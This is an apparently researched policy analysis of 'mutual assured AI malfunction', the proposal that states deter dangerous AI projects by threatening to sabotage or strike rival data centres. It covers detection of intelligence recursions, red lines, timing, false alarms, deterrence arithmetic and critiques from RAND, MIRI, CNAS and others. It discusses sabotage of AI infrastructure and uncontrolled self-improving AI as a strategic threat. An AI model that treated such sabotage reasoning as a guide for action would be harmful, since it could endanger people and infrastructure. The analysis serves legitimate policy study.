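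A government could use that argument sincerely or as an excuse. International law generally permits force in self-defence against an armed attack and, on some readings, an imminent one, but training an AI is not obviously either. The argument is strongest when a recursion is already under way and its declared aim is to dominate everyone else. It is much weaker for an unfinished data centre whose owner says it is for customer service, though a challenger might find it easiest to attack at that stage.

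### How does it differ from nuclear deterrence?

Under mutual assured destruction, a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect the victim to punish it by destroying it in return. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a rival disables the leading state's AI project before that state can use it, and does not target its cities.

Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM would not work as well as nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and victims might not be able to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this judges MAIM by the wrong standard.

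A challenger under MAIM moves first, so it doesn't need weapons that can ride out an attack and hit back. It only has to be able to reach the project. (It might still need its nuclear-armed submarines to discourage the leader from retaliating, so nuclear weapons remain in the background.)

The proposal argues that sabotage can deter even when the saboteur is anonymous. Anonymous sabotage can ruin a project as thoroughly as any other kind, and a leader who expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

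The damage from sabotage doesn't depend on the victim knowing who did it, but other parts of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal do. They want challengers to communicate growing discomfort by moving up the escalation ladder, and they say that early escalations can show a leader that it has crossed a line. A leader that mistakes covert sabotage for a software fault won't receive the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. So a challenger can't easily use the same attack to sabotage in secret and send a warning.

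MAIM also has a more modest aim than mutual assured destruction, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They don't claim it must stop every project. Even a leader that insisted on racing would have to spend money protecting itself, might choose less risky methods, and would confirm its rivals' suspicions by refusing to negotiate. Whether the threat would do more than that is disputed, since a leader loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or its rivals destroy it.

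Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think that a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja reject a red line at "AGI" because they consider the term too vague for anyone to know what to avoid. Critics doubt that an outsider would detect a recursion in time.

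In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited what they called the ongoing American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme as a current comparison. The two countries have since gone to war again, so the comparison now supports their critics' case at least as well as their own.

### Other plans that rely on force

Yudkowsky's proposal in *TIME* also allows attacks on data centres, but as a way to enforce a treaty. He wanted countries to agree on a limit to the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower it as algorithms improved. They would track every advanced chip sold. Governments and armies would not be exempt, and the signatories would use force against anyone who exceeded the limit, including countries that had never signed the treaty.

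Hendrycks and colleagues instead put the threat of sabotage before any treaty, and they hope that governments living under that threat will eventually want one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them, so a working threat of sabotage has to come before a serious agreement. The advantage of Yudkowsky's version is that everyone knows the rule before anyone enforces it, while MAIM doesn't have to wait for Washington and Beijing to sign a treaty.

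Yudkowsky's ban would also bind the states that enforced it. Under MAIM, a challenger could sabotage a rival's recursion while continuing its own ordinary AI research, and might welcome the chance to catch up. This makes MAIM easier for governments to accept, but the victim would find it harder to believe that the challenger acted for everybody's safety.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage" that is close to MAIM. Countries slow each other's AI development by sabotaging it or threatening to, without ever agreeing on a halt. Barnett and Scher present this as one possible future, but they would much prefer an agreed halt.

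The proposal works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out criminals but not secure enough to keep out states. If a criminal gang or terrorist group can steal a powerful model, threats between the two governments won't stop the danger from spreading. If even a foreign intelligence service can't get in, covert sabotage is no longer a credible threat, and a challenger can threaten only a missile strike.

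Hendrycks and colleagues need much the same balance, because they want to keep AI away from rogue actors while leaving every major project vulnerable to its rivals. This balance might be possible, since states have far more money, patience and spies than criminals do. But nobody can set a data centre's security to a precise level, and hackers sometimes get hold of tools that governments developed. A company protecting a model worth billions of dollars would also not want to leave it exposed to the Chinese or American secret services.

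### What did the CNAS report recommend?

By the summer of 2026 the idea of attacking AI projects had reached a mainstream Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August, Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration, considers how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what each country would do.

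Press coverage focused mostly on the idea of bombing data centers. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported that Stokes had suggested doing so. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, described the strikes as a recommendation.

Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb China. The two closest to preventive sabotage are that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. He also recommends tracking progress towards AGI and discussing it with China through diplomatic channels.

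Stokes presents the attacks as options for a country that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. According to TechRadar, Stokes calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous one. He also writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but TechRadar's summary omits the "might" and states that they wouldn't.

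But at an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. His report also discusses preventive strikes, before China has AGI. He seems to want the government to study and prepare for an attack, without recommending that it carry one out. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought even that went too far, and said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in the future.

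Stokes himself gives a good argument for restraint. CNAS concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If that conclusion is right, a challenger would usually have time to respond after its rival built AGI, and would have much less reason to risk a war beforehand. Stokes also doubts that AGI matters as much to China's AI community as to Silicon Valley's.

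Theft, which Stokes recommends, fits this view better than bombing does. Stealing the technology would end China's monopoly without destroying anything, and a country that expected to have its own copy soon would be less afraid of falling permanently behind. Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify the theft, but he admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

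The CNAS report shares some of MAIM's options, but Stokes's recommendations are for the United States alone, which is ahead at present and would need them only if China made a surprise breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues ask each country to accept that its own projects are legitimate targets too. TechRadar's writer asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM, the answer would depend on whether the Americans had started a recursion and whether milder measures could stop it.

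Stokes also uses AGI as his threshold, which Hendrycks and Khoja reject. He acknowledges that AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment or in a form that anyone can observe. This may not matter much for internal planning, but a public threat based on this threshold would leave China guessing which of its projects might bring an attack.

### How did China react?

A commentary in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons and that "China will not let this fantasy succeed". The writer was particularly worried that CNAS is close to the American government. Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and Stokes might return to government and take these ideas with him.

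Some of the commentary was unfair. Stokes was describing how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons when he spoke of working backwards "from the science to the policy implications", but the Global Times quoted the remark as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. It also left out his recommendation that the two countries talk to each other about AGI.

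But the Global Times's main objection applies to MAIM as well. It warned that the global digital order will collapse if a country can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that inspections can separate the few dangerous projects from everything else. To get that protection, China would have to let foreigners inspect its most important computers, and an American threat to bomb them might make it less willing to agree.

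The commentary is not a government statement, and state newspapers often use harsher language than diplomats. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. They were due to discuss it again in Washington later in September. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to use talks like these to explain what they would regard as intolerable. But the Global Times took a think tank's discussion of the same question as a sign of war fever, so an American official who raised it in such talks would find it hard to make it sound reassuring.

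## Could a rival's project be detected and stopped in time?

To stop a rival's AI project, a challenger has to find it, recognise when it becomes dangerous, and delay it long enough to change the outcome. If the challenger had a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and the chances were independent, it would stop the project only about a third of the time.

### Finding the project

A rival's data centres are the easy part of its project to detect. The largest use as much electricity as a fair-sized city and stay where they are for years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a large national project easily. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists 11 big sites, ten in the United States and one in China, using public information from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Their power use ranged from 189 megawatts at Google's site in Nebraska to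 751 megawatts at Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana, which had cost about $24 billion. A government with spy satellites could presumably make a better list.

A state monitoring a rival would have to keep its list of data centers up to date. Clancy and Naugle give 279 megawatts for Colossus 2, a site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In September 2026, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put it at about 946 megawatts and ranked it the largest in operation.

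Power use is a poor guide even to how much computing a site can do. Alibaba's site in the Chinese district of Zhangbei draws 70 percent more power than Clancy and Naugle give for Colossus 2, but has 40 percent less computing. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell what the computers are doing. Training a new model uses power fairly steadily, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand, so an outsider with good data might tell the two apart. But an intelligence recursion would involve running existing models around the clock as well as training new ones, and a busy commercial site also does both.

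Jason Ross Arnold thinks these difficulties could wreck MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he objects that the proposal relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data might matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

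The R1 example probably understates how hard detection would be. Washington found out about R1 because DeepSeek published it, and a government hiding recursive self-improvement would publish nothing. Clancy and Naugle's model could also miss such progress, since it measures a country's AI power mainly by its total computing and leaves out improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

MAIM's clearest trigger is AI research without human help, so a challenger would most want to know how much of a rival's research AI already does. Only the developers measure this. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code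 the company merged in May. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", which can work under human direction on well-defined tasks and complete ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These figures measure different things, so a foreign analyst couldn't use them to work out which company was closer to a recursion. The companies could also stop publishing them. A high figure now impresses investors, but if it might provoke an attack, a company would have good reason to count in a way that produced a lower one.

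Arnold also argues that detection is difficult because there are so many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States, some with several sites, and more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. He thinks China can currently monitor its rival more easily, because Western laboratories have poor security and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some information, but they have close ties to the state and are probably much harder to infiltrate. The United States might therefore be more likely than China to misjudge its rival.

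Spying can also make matters worse. A spy who can measure how far a project has got can usually steal from it too, so the leader cannot tell a worried observer from a thief. Arnold adds that a state in China's position might spread false information to look less advanced than it is, which would be rational if it feared sabotage. Rivals would therefore expect a leader to play down its progress whether or not it was dangerous, and would discount even honest reassurances.

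His remaining worry is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad understood what had happened. How much this matters depends on what evidence the challenger is waiting for.

### Where is the line?

A company could approach fully autonomous AI research so gradually that nobody noticed when it crossed that threshold. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), compares this to "salami slicing" in Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor takes steps too small to justify a response. A company whose AI did 95 percent of the research could keep a few people on to approve results they might no longer understand, and truthfully say that the research wasn't fully autonomous.

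A challenger could instead draw the line earlier, at models *able* to automate AI research. But companies can produce that ability without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming for paying customers will generally also be better at programming new AI. Abecassis points out that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training through further training and the software around it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a small amount of extra training on an existing model might be enough to cross a line. A foreign government would have very little warning if that happened.

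Hendrycks and Khoja defend inexact red lines by pointing to the law, which constrains people even though it is full of deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". They argue that tax law, which tries to be precise, is unusually fragile. Ambiguity could make a leader more careful, since a company that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. But it doesn't help the challenger decide whether the leader has crossed the line. A court decides what was reasonable after the event, with evidence from both sides, while the challenger would have to decide alone and beforehand, using whatever its spies had gathered.

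Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks and inspections to make the line clearer over time. Abecassis thinks this part of the proposal is circular. The challenger is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but without inspections it can't tell which projects have crossed it. The challenger could instead threaten ordinary AI services or things unrelated to AI until the leader let inspectors in. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

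The problem may be less circular than he suggests. Espionage provides some information to start with, and a leader with a harmless project might admit inspectors to avoid a mistaken attack. A leader with something to hide would refuse, so a refusal is some evidence of a hidden project, though many harmless companies would also refuse to show a rival country their secrets.

Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in one place, both of which outsiders can observe. But a line strict enough to rule out a recursion might also rule out much of the existing industry. Barnett and Scher consider having countries dismantle data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They add that if AIs capable of automating research already existed,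 countries might also have to delete those AIs, and it would be difficult to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

### How much time would a challenger have?

Barnett and Scher say a standoff is stable only if countries can detect and respond to dangerous AI work faster than any of them can "break out", meaning secretly advance beyond the permitted level. Abecassis thinks a recursion might go too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, and answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has run a recursion, so both sides are guessing how far AI research can speed up before it runs short of computing power or ideas.

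A challenger acts in time if

detection lag + decision time + time to act < time until nobody can stop the project

The table compares three challengers using invented response times. The two-week recursion represents the fast view, and the other two fall within Hendrycks and Khoja's range.

| Challenger | Detect + decide + act | Recursion takes 2 weeks | Recursion takes 13 weeks | Recursion takes 52 weeks |
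|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good spies, sabotage ready | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 weeks | 2 weeks late | 9 weeks to spare | 48 weeks to spare |
| Average spies, sabotage ready | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 weeks | 8 weeks late | 3 weeks to spare | 42 weeks to spare |
| Unprepared | 12 + 8 + 10 = 30 weeks | 28 weeks late | 17 weeks late | 22 weeks to spare |

If a recursion takes two weeks, even the best-prepared challenger is too late. It would have to attack before the recursion began, or set up an automatic response and trust it not to misfire. A year-long recursion would give even an unprepared government enough time. Preparation matters most in the middle column, at the short end of Hendrycks and Khoja's range. They say months to years would give rivals "plenty of time", which seems too confident when the second challenger has only three weeks to spare.

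Those three weeks could easily disappear. A challenger has to act before the leader's AI is good enough to protect the project, which may be well before the AI is superintelligent. If the AI reached that point halfway through a 13-week recursion, the second challenger would be three and a half weeks late. It could also be late if it climbed MAIM's escalation ladder, as the proposal recommends. If it tried covert sabotage first and needed four weeks to find out whether that had worked, it would not be ready to move up to an open cyberattack until week 14. A short recursion therefore favours a challenger that begins with its most violent option.

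Decisions could take longer than the table assumes. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), no office in the US government is currently responsible for extending US deterrence methods to threats specific to AI. That research agenda concerns protecting American AI projects, but a government that hasn't decided who would plan their defence probably couldn't decide quickly to attack a rival's. Barnett and Scher also question whether there would be time to act, because slow-moving governments may not have developed methods of sabotage by the time they need them.

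Delay also matters more during a recursion than at other times. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a rival whose recursion was detected after six weeks would already have done research that would ordinarily take more than a year.

### False alarms

A challenger that rushes is more likely to attack the wrong project. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. He also imagines the opposite mistake, in which American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence without interference.

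Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose that 100 large AI projects look much alike from outside and that two of them are recursions. A challenger's analysts raise the alarm over 90 percent of recursions, but also over 10 percent of ordinary projects. On average, they would raise about 12 alarms, and fewer than two would be real, because ordinary projects are so much more common. If the challenger attacked after every alarm, it would disable about ten harmless projects to stop about two dangerous ones.

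A government could demand stronger evidence. Suppose the analysts then flagged only 1 percent of ordinary projects, but also only 60 percent of recursions. Slightly more than half of their alarms would now be real, but they would miss 40 percent of recursions, up from 10 percent. A government that thinks a missed recursion would mean permanent defeat might well return to the looser standard and accept the false alarms.

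More time would help a challenger avoid this choice, because analysts could check a first suspicion against other evidence. The second challenger in the timing table, which faces a 13-week recursion, could spend up to three more weeks on checking. The two problems therefore make each other worse, because the faster a recursion might be, the weaker the evidence a challenger would have to act on.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This is a stronger objection to bombing than to quiet sabotage, because a challenger that secretly slowed a harmless project might never have to justify it, even though the sabotage would be wrong and probably illegal.

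### How much delay would an attack buy?

If the challenger found the right project and still had time to act, it would have many possible targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the buildings and the chip supply, and Clancy and Naugle list electricity, water, data and skilled workers as things a project can't do without. In their model, having plenty of one input doesn't make up for a shortage of another, since chips are useless without the power to run them.

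But their model is qualitative, and can't say how many months a project would lose if a particular input failed. A rough estimate is possible if research slows in proportion to the computing that the leader loses. On that assumption,

delay = share of computing lost × time needed to replace it

Of the ten American sites on Clancy and Naugle's list, the largest has about 17 percent of the combined computing power, and the largest three together have about half. Suppose that the government made the owners pool their computers in an emergency, and that replacing a destroyed site took a year. Destroying the largest site would then delay American AI research by about two months, and destroying the largest three would delay it by about six. Even destroying all ten would delay it by only a year.

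The true delay might be shorter, because companies also use their computers to serve customers. Clancy and Naugle cite estimates that training recently used nearly 70 percent of AI data centre capacity. If the rest was serving customers and could switch to research, the leader could lose its largest site without slowing its research, though it would have less capacity to serve customers. Losing its three largest sites would delay its research by a little over three months.

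The delay could also be longer. Some training runs may need more computing in one place than the surviving sites could provide. A single company that got no help from its competitors might lose most of its computing in one attack. Replacing a site could take much longer than a year if the challenger also cut off the supply of chips. If replacement took two years, losing the three largest sites would cause a delay of about a year under the simple assumption. However, cutting off new chips would not affect those already installed, and a challenger that depended on the same factories would also run short.

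MAIM's RAND critic is much more pessimistic about attacks, and claims that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a challenger doesn't need to destroy a whole industry to stop one recursion. That is probably true while the recursion is confined to one or two enormous sites, but it would stop being true once the leader had moved it elsewhere.

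A rival could find it fairly easy to move its project, because a surviving copy of the model would run on other machines and the engineers would still be there to work on it. Abecassis expects developers, who monitor training closely, to notice most interference and go back to the last good version. He notes that even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges within its reach undamaged. AI hardware varies more than those centrifuges and has many owners, and someone can switch off the power before the damage spreads.

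Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and a game's outcome depends heavily on what its designers believe about sabotage.

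An attack late in a recursion would achieve less than an early one, because better algorithms would survive the loss of the hardware. If the leader had already found ways to do the same research with a quarter of the computing power, it could lose three-quarters of its machines and still work as fast as it had at the beginning. A challenger that waited for conclusive evidence would therefore gain less by attacking.

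### Would a delay be enough?

Sabotage that delayed the leader by six months could be decisive for a challenger only four months behind. The challenger would move ahead, assuming the former leader didn't damage its projects in return, but the former leader would then have strong reason to attack it. For a country as far behind as Russia, a six-month delay would be useful mainly for negotiating.

A challenger could also attack repeatedly. If the attacks set the leader back six months every year, a project with two years of work left would take four. This might count as a success by MAIM's standard, since the proposal is meant only to gain time. Barnett and Scher are unsure that repeated sabotage could continue that long, because the attackers may run out of methods as the defenders fix weaknesses.

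Whether a delay is enough depends largely on how the two governments use it. Sabotage could give diplomats another year, but they would be negotiating while their countries wrecked each other's most valuable technology. A challenger with no plan for the extra time would be relying mostly on its next attack also succeeding.

### The trouble with good security

The leader could make detection and sabotage harder just by protecting its project against theft. Measures such as vetting staff, isolating networks and watching for unusual activity also stop foreign spies from finding out whether a recursion is under way and saboteurs from interfering with it. The owners of a well-secured project are therefore harder to deter, because they have less reason to expect sabotage to succeed.

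Good security would leave the challenger just as afraid, because it would prevent theft and spying as well as covert sabotage. If the challenger could steal a copy of the leader's AI, it might not need to stop the project, and if it could spy on the project, it might discover that there was nothing to fear. *Against racing to AGI* expects AI to improve security, since better surveillance may make it almost impossible to interfere with a project secretly. If cyberattacks stopped working too, only the threat of missiles would be left, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

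Protecting a project against missiles is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a very large data centre would slow its construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Its owners might be unable to expand the site later if they needed ten times as many chips. Rivals would probably notice the digging and could try to sabotage the site before it was finished.

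A secret site would be cheaper, but it would only work if nobody found it. At present, a rival would have to hide hundreds of megawatts of power use and a huge number of chips. Hiding a site will get easier if better algorithms let developers do the same work with less power and fewer chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments start tracking every AI chip now, before anyone builds such a site, and agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

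They also ask how countries could expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors", and whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". MAIM does depend on some such selective weakness, absurd as it sounds. Inspections could let a rival see what a project was doing without leaving its networks open to thieves. For stopping a project, Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states shut down dangerous projects without breaking into them. The leader would be giving a rival some control over the most valuable computers in the country, and would need to be very sure that the rival wouldn't use the switch just to get ahead.

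## Would threats of sabotage deter a project or start a war?

A threat of sabotage gives a leader little reason to give up its AI project, because it loses the project either way. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), their response to MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting a programme would entail "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack on it.

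Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a government has a great deal to gain by not launching a nuclear attack, because it keeps its cities, army and missiles.

### What would the leader lose by stopping?

The objection depends on two outcomes being equally bad for the leader. Let V be the value to the leader of a successful project, H the value of holding back, and S the value of going ahead and suffering sabotage. The threat deters the leader if the chance of sabotage is higher than

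(V − H) / (V − S)

If H and S are equal, the fraction is 1, and only the certainty of sabotage would deter the leader. The table uses invented values, with V set at 1, and includes three cases in which H and S differ.

| Situation | Holding back (H) | Suffering sabotage (S) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops alone, and sabotage costs it only the project | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
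| Sabotage also wastes years of investment | 0.7 | 0.65 | 86% |
| As above, but rivals stop their projects too | 0.8 | 0.65 | 57% |
| As above, but the leader continues with a slower, safer method | 0.9 | 0.65 | 29% |

A challenger with a one-in-three chance of stopping the project could deter the leader only in the last case. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply to the RAND critics relies on a case of this kind. MAIM's threats mainly concern a recursion, so a leader has a reason to choose a different method. It would keep its engineers, its computers and most of what it hoped to gain, so even a fairly unreliable threat might persuade it to switch.

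The threat could therefore influence which methods a project uses, but it could not stop the project. Even that influence depends on the challenger being able to tell which method the leader is using. It would also do less for a challenger that fears conquest than for one that fears an uncontrolled AI, because a leader that reached a decisive advantage slowly and carefully would still have that advantage.

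As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, hardening the project would leave the leader less money for research, but it could also keep a threat of sabotage from deterring the leader. Suppose the leader faces a 60 percent chance of sabotage in the third case in the table. Going ahead is then worth 0.79, slightly less than holding back, so the threat deters the leader. If the leader can halve the chance of sabotage by spending 0.05 on protection, going ahead is worth about 0.85 after the expense, and the threat fails. Hardening helps the challenger only if it is expensive or doesn't work very well.

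They add that a leader which secured its project against attack and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. But it might have secured the project only for fear of theft, and refused to negotiate to avoid looking weak. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American politicians might call a settlement made under such threats giving in to blackmail, even if it was in the country's interest.

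The challenger could make the threat more frightening by promising to attack more than the project. If sabotage and its consequences would leave the leader with only 0.4, a 50 percent chance of that outcome would be enough to make it stop even alone. The top of MAIM's escalation ladder serves this purpose, but it is also the part of the threat that a challenger would be most afraid to carry out.

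A threat can also make the leader hurry. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. So a leader that believed the threat might decide it was safest to finish early and in secret. It would then have less time for safety work, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja want.

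These replies don't fully answer the RAND objection. The threat of sabotage gives a leader little reason to stop *alone*. It has more reason to stop if its rivals would stop too, but then much of that reason comes from the agreement rather than the threat. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that everyone hold back and races only because it expects the others to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state would want to race even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. If they are right, evidence that its rivals are holding back would do more to persuade a leader to stop than a threat would.

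### Should the leader leave its project exposed?

MAIM's supporters and its RAND critics draw opposite lessons from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that no state can successfully bid for dominance. Mazarr replies that this gets mutual assured destruction backwards, because each superpower was deterred by its inability to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. He thinks a standing threat to strike first would undermine that kind of stability.

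He would rather have states disperse, hide and defend their AI infrastructure until an attacker could no longer expect to get away with a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient, both to deter conflict and to avoid disrupting American progress.

The superpowers protected their missiles but, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, left their cities mostly undefended. An AI project could resemble either a missile or a city, depending on how much advantage it would give. A project that keeps a country roughly level with its rival is like a protected missile, since neither side gains much by attacking it. But if the project is about to make every other country's missiles useless, protecting it removes the rivals' last chance to respond.

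Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so he can recommend resilience without worrying much that a rival will see its last chance to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden leap, in which case hardening projects could provoke a strike. But their policy of leaving projects exposed would invite needless attacks if progress turned out to be gradual.

### Would a challenger carry out the threat?

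Most specialists who have looked at the question think a preventive attack is unlikely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms.

Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a government expects, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The newsletter Import AI quotes the published version as finding that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for reaching AGI first. These are roughly the same conditions as in the bargaining model.

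With AI, a government would have to believe much of this before seeing much evidence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Mazarr adds that neither government currently seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese officials see a gradual contest over who puts AI to use.

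Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Warning leaders that AI could transform the balance of power might help them prepare, but it might also make them more inclined to order preventive attacks. An adviser who wanted to make MAIM's threats credible would have to give leaders that warning.

Even a convinced challenger might be deterred from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination, which might never come, rather than nuclear war. Attitudes would also have to change a great deal before firing missiles at a data centre seemed an acceptable response to training an AI, which is currently a normal commercial activity.

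Oscar Delaney, writing later for IAPS, estimated only about a 25 percent chance that the process Hendrycks and colleagues forecast will happen. He reached this figure by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did so, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

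The same figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does *not* back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). War is most likely in this case, though the Americans might instead carry on at better-protected sites. On Delaney's numbers, effective sabotage would make the leader back down three times for every two times it didn't.

These are one researcher's guesses, and the steps are not really independent. Delaney himself says China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. Still, the numbers are useful because they separate two claims that people often treat as one: that a challenger would attack, and that the attack would lead to peace.

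### Might the leader strike first?

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to *preserve* a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result. MAIM is mostly about a lagging country attacking the leader, but this finding suggests that people should worry at least as much about an attack by the leader.

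This conclusion is consistent with their own variables. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be guessing. The state with AGI might also have used it to improve its cyberattacks and defences, so an attack would be more likely to work and less likely to bring serious retaliation. In the nuclear cases, too, the attackers were usually stronger than their targets.

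A leading state that had finished its own recursion could call its rival's a threat to everybody, and even describe an attack on it as enforcement of MAIM. Under the doctrine, states are supposed to sabotage dangerous projects, and a state is likely to find other countries' projects more dangerous than its own.

### The case for expecting an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* criticizes people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude, among other things, that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence.

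On those assumptions, the race could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence was, but the argument for racing depends on their realising it. The United States might hide the project, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, but then the race would have to be close and the United States couldn't count on winning.

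Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the challenger as American superintelligence. But they think a challenger might believe it could keep a war limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons, or in the worst case small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States wouldn't respond with its full arsenal. Having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because ordering one would seem less dangerous.

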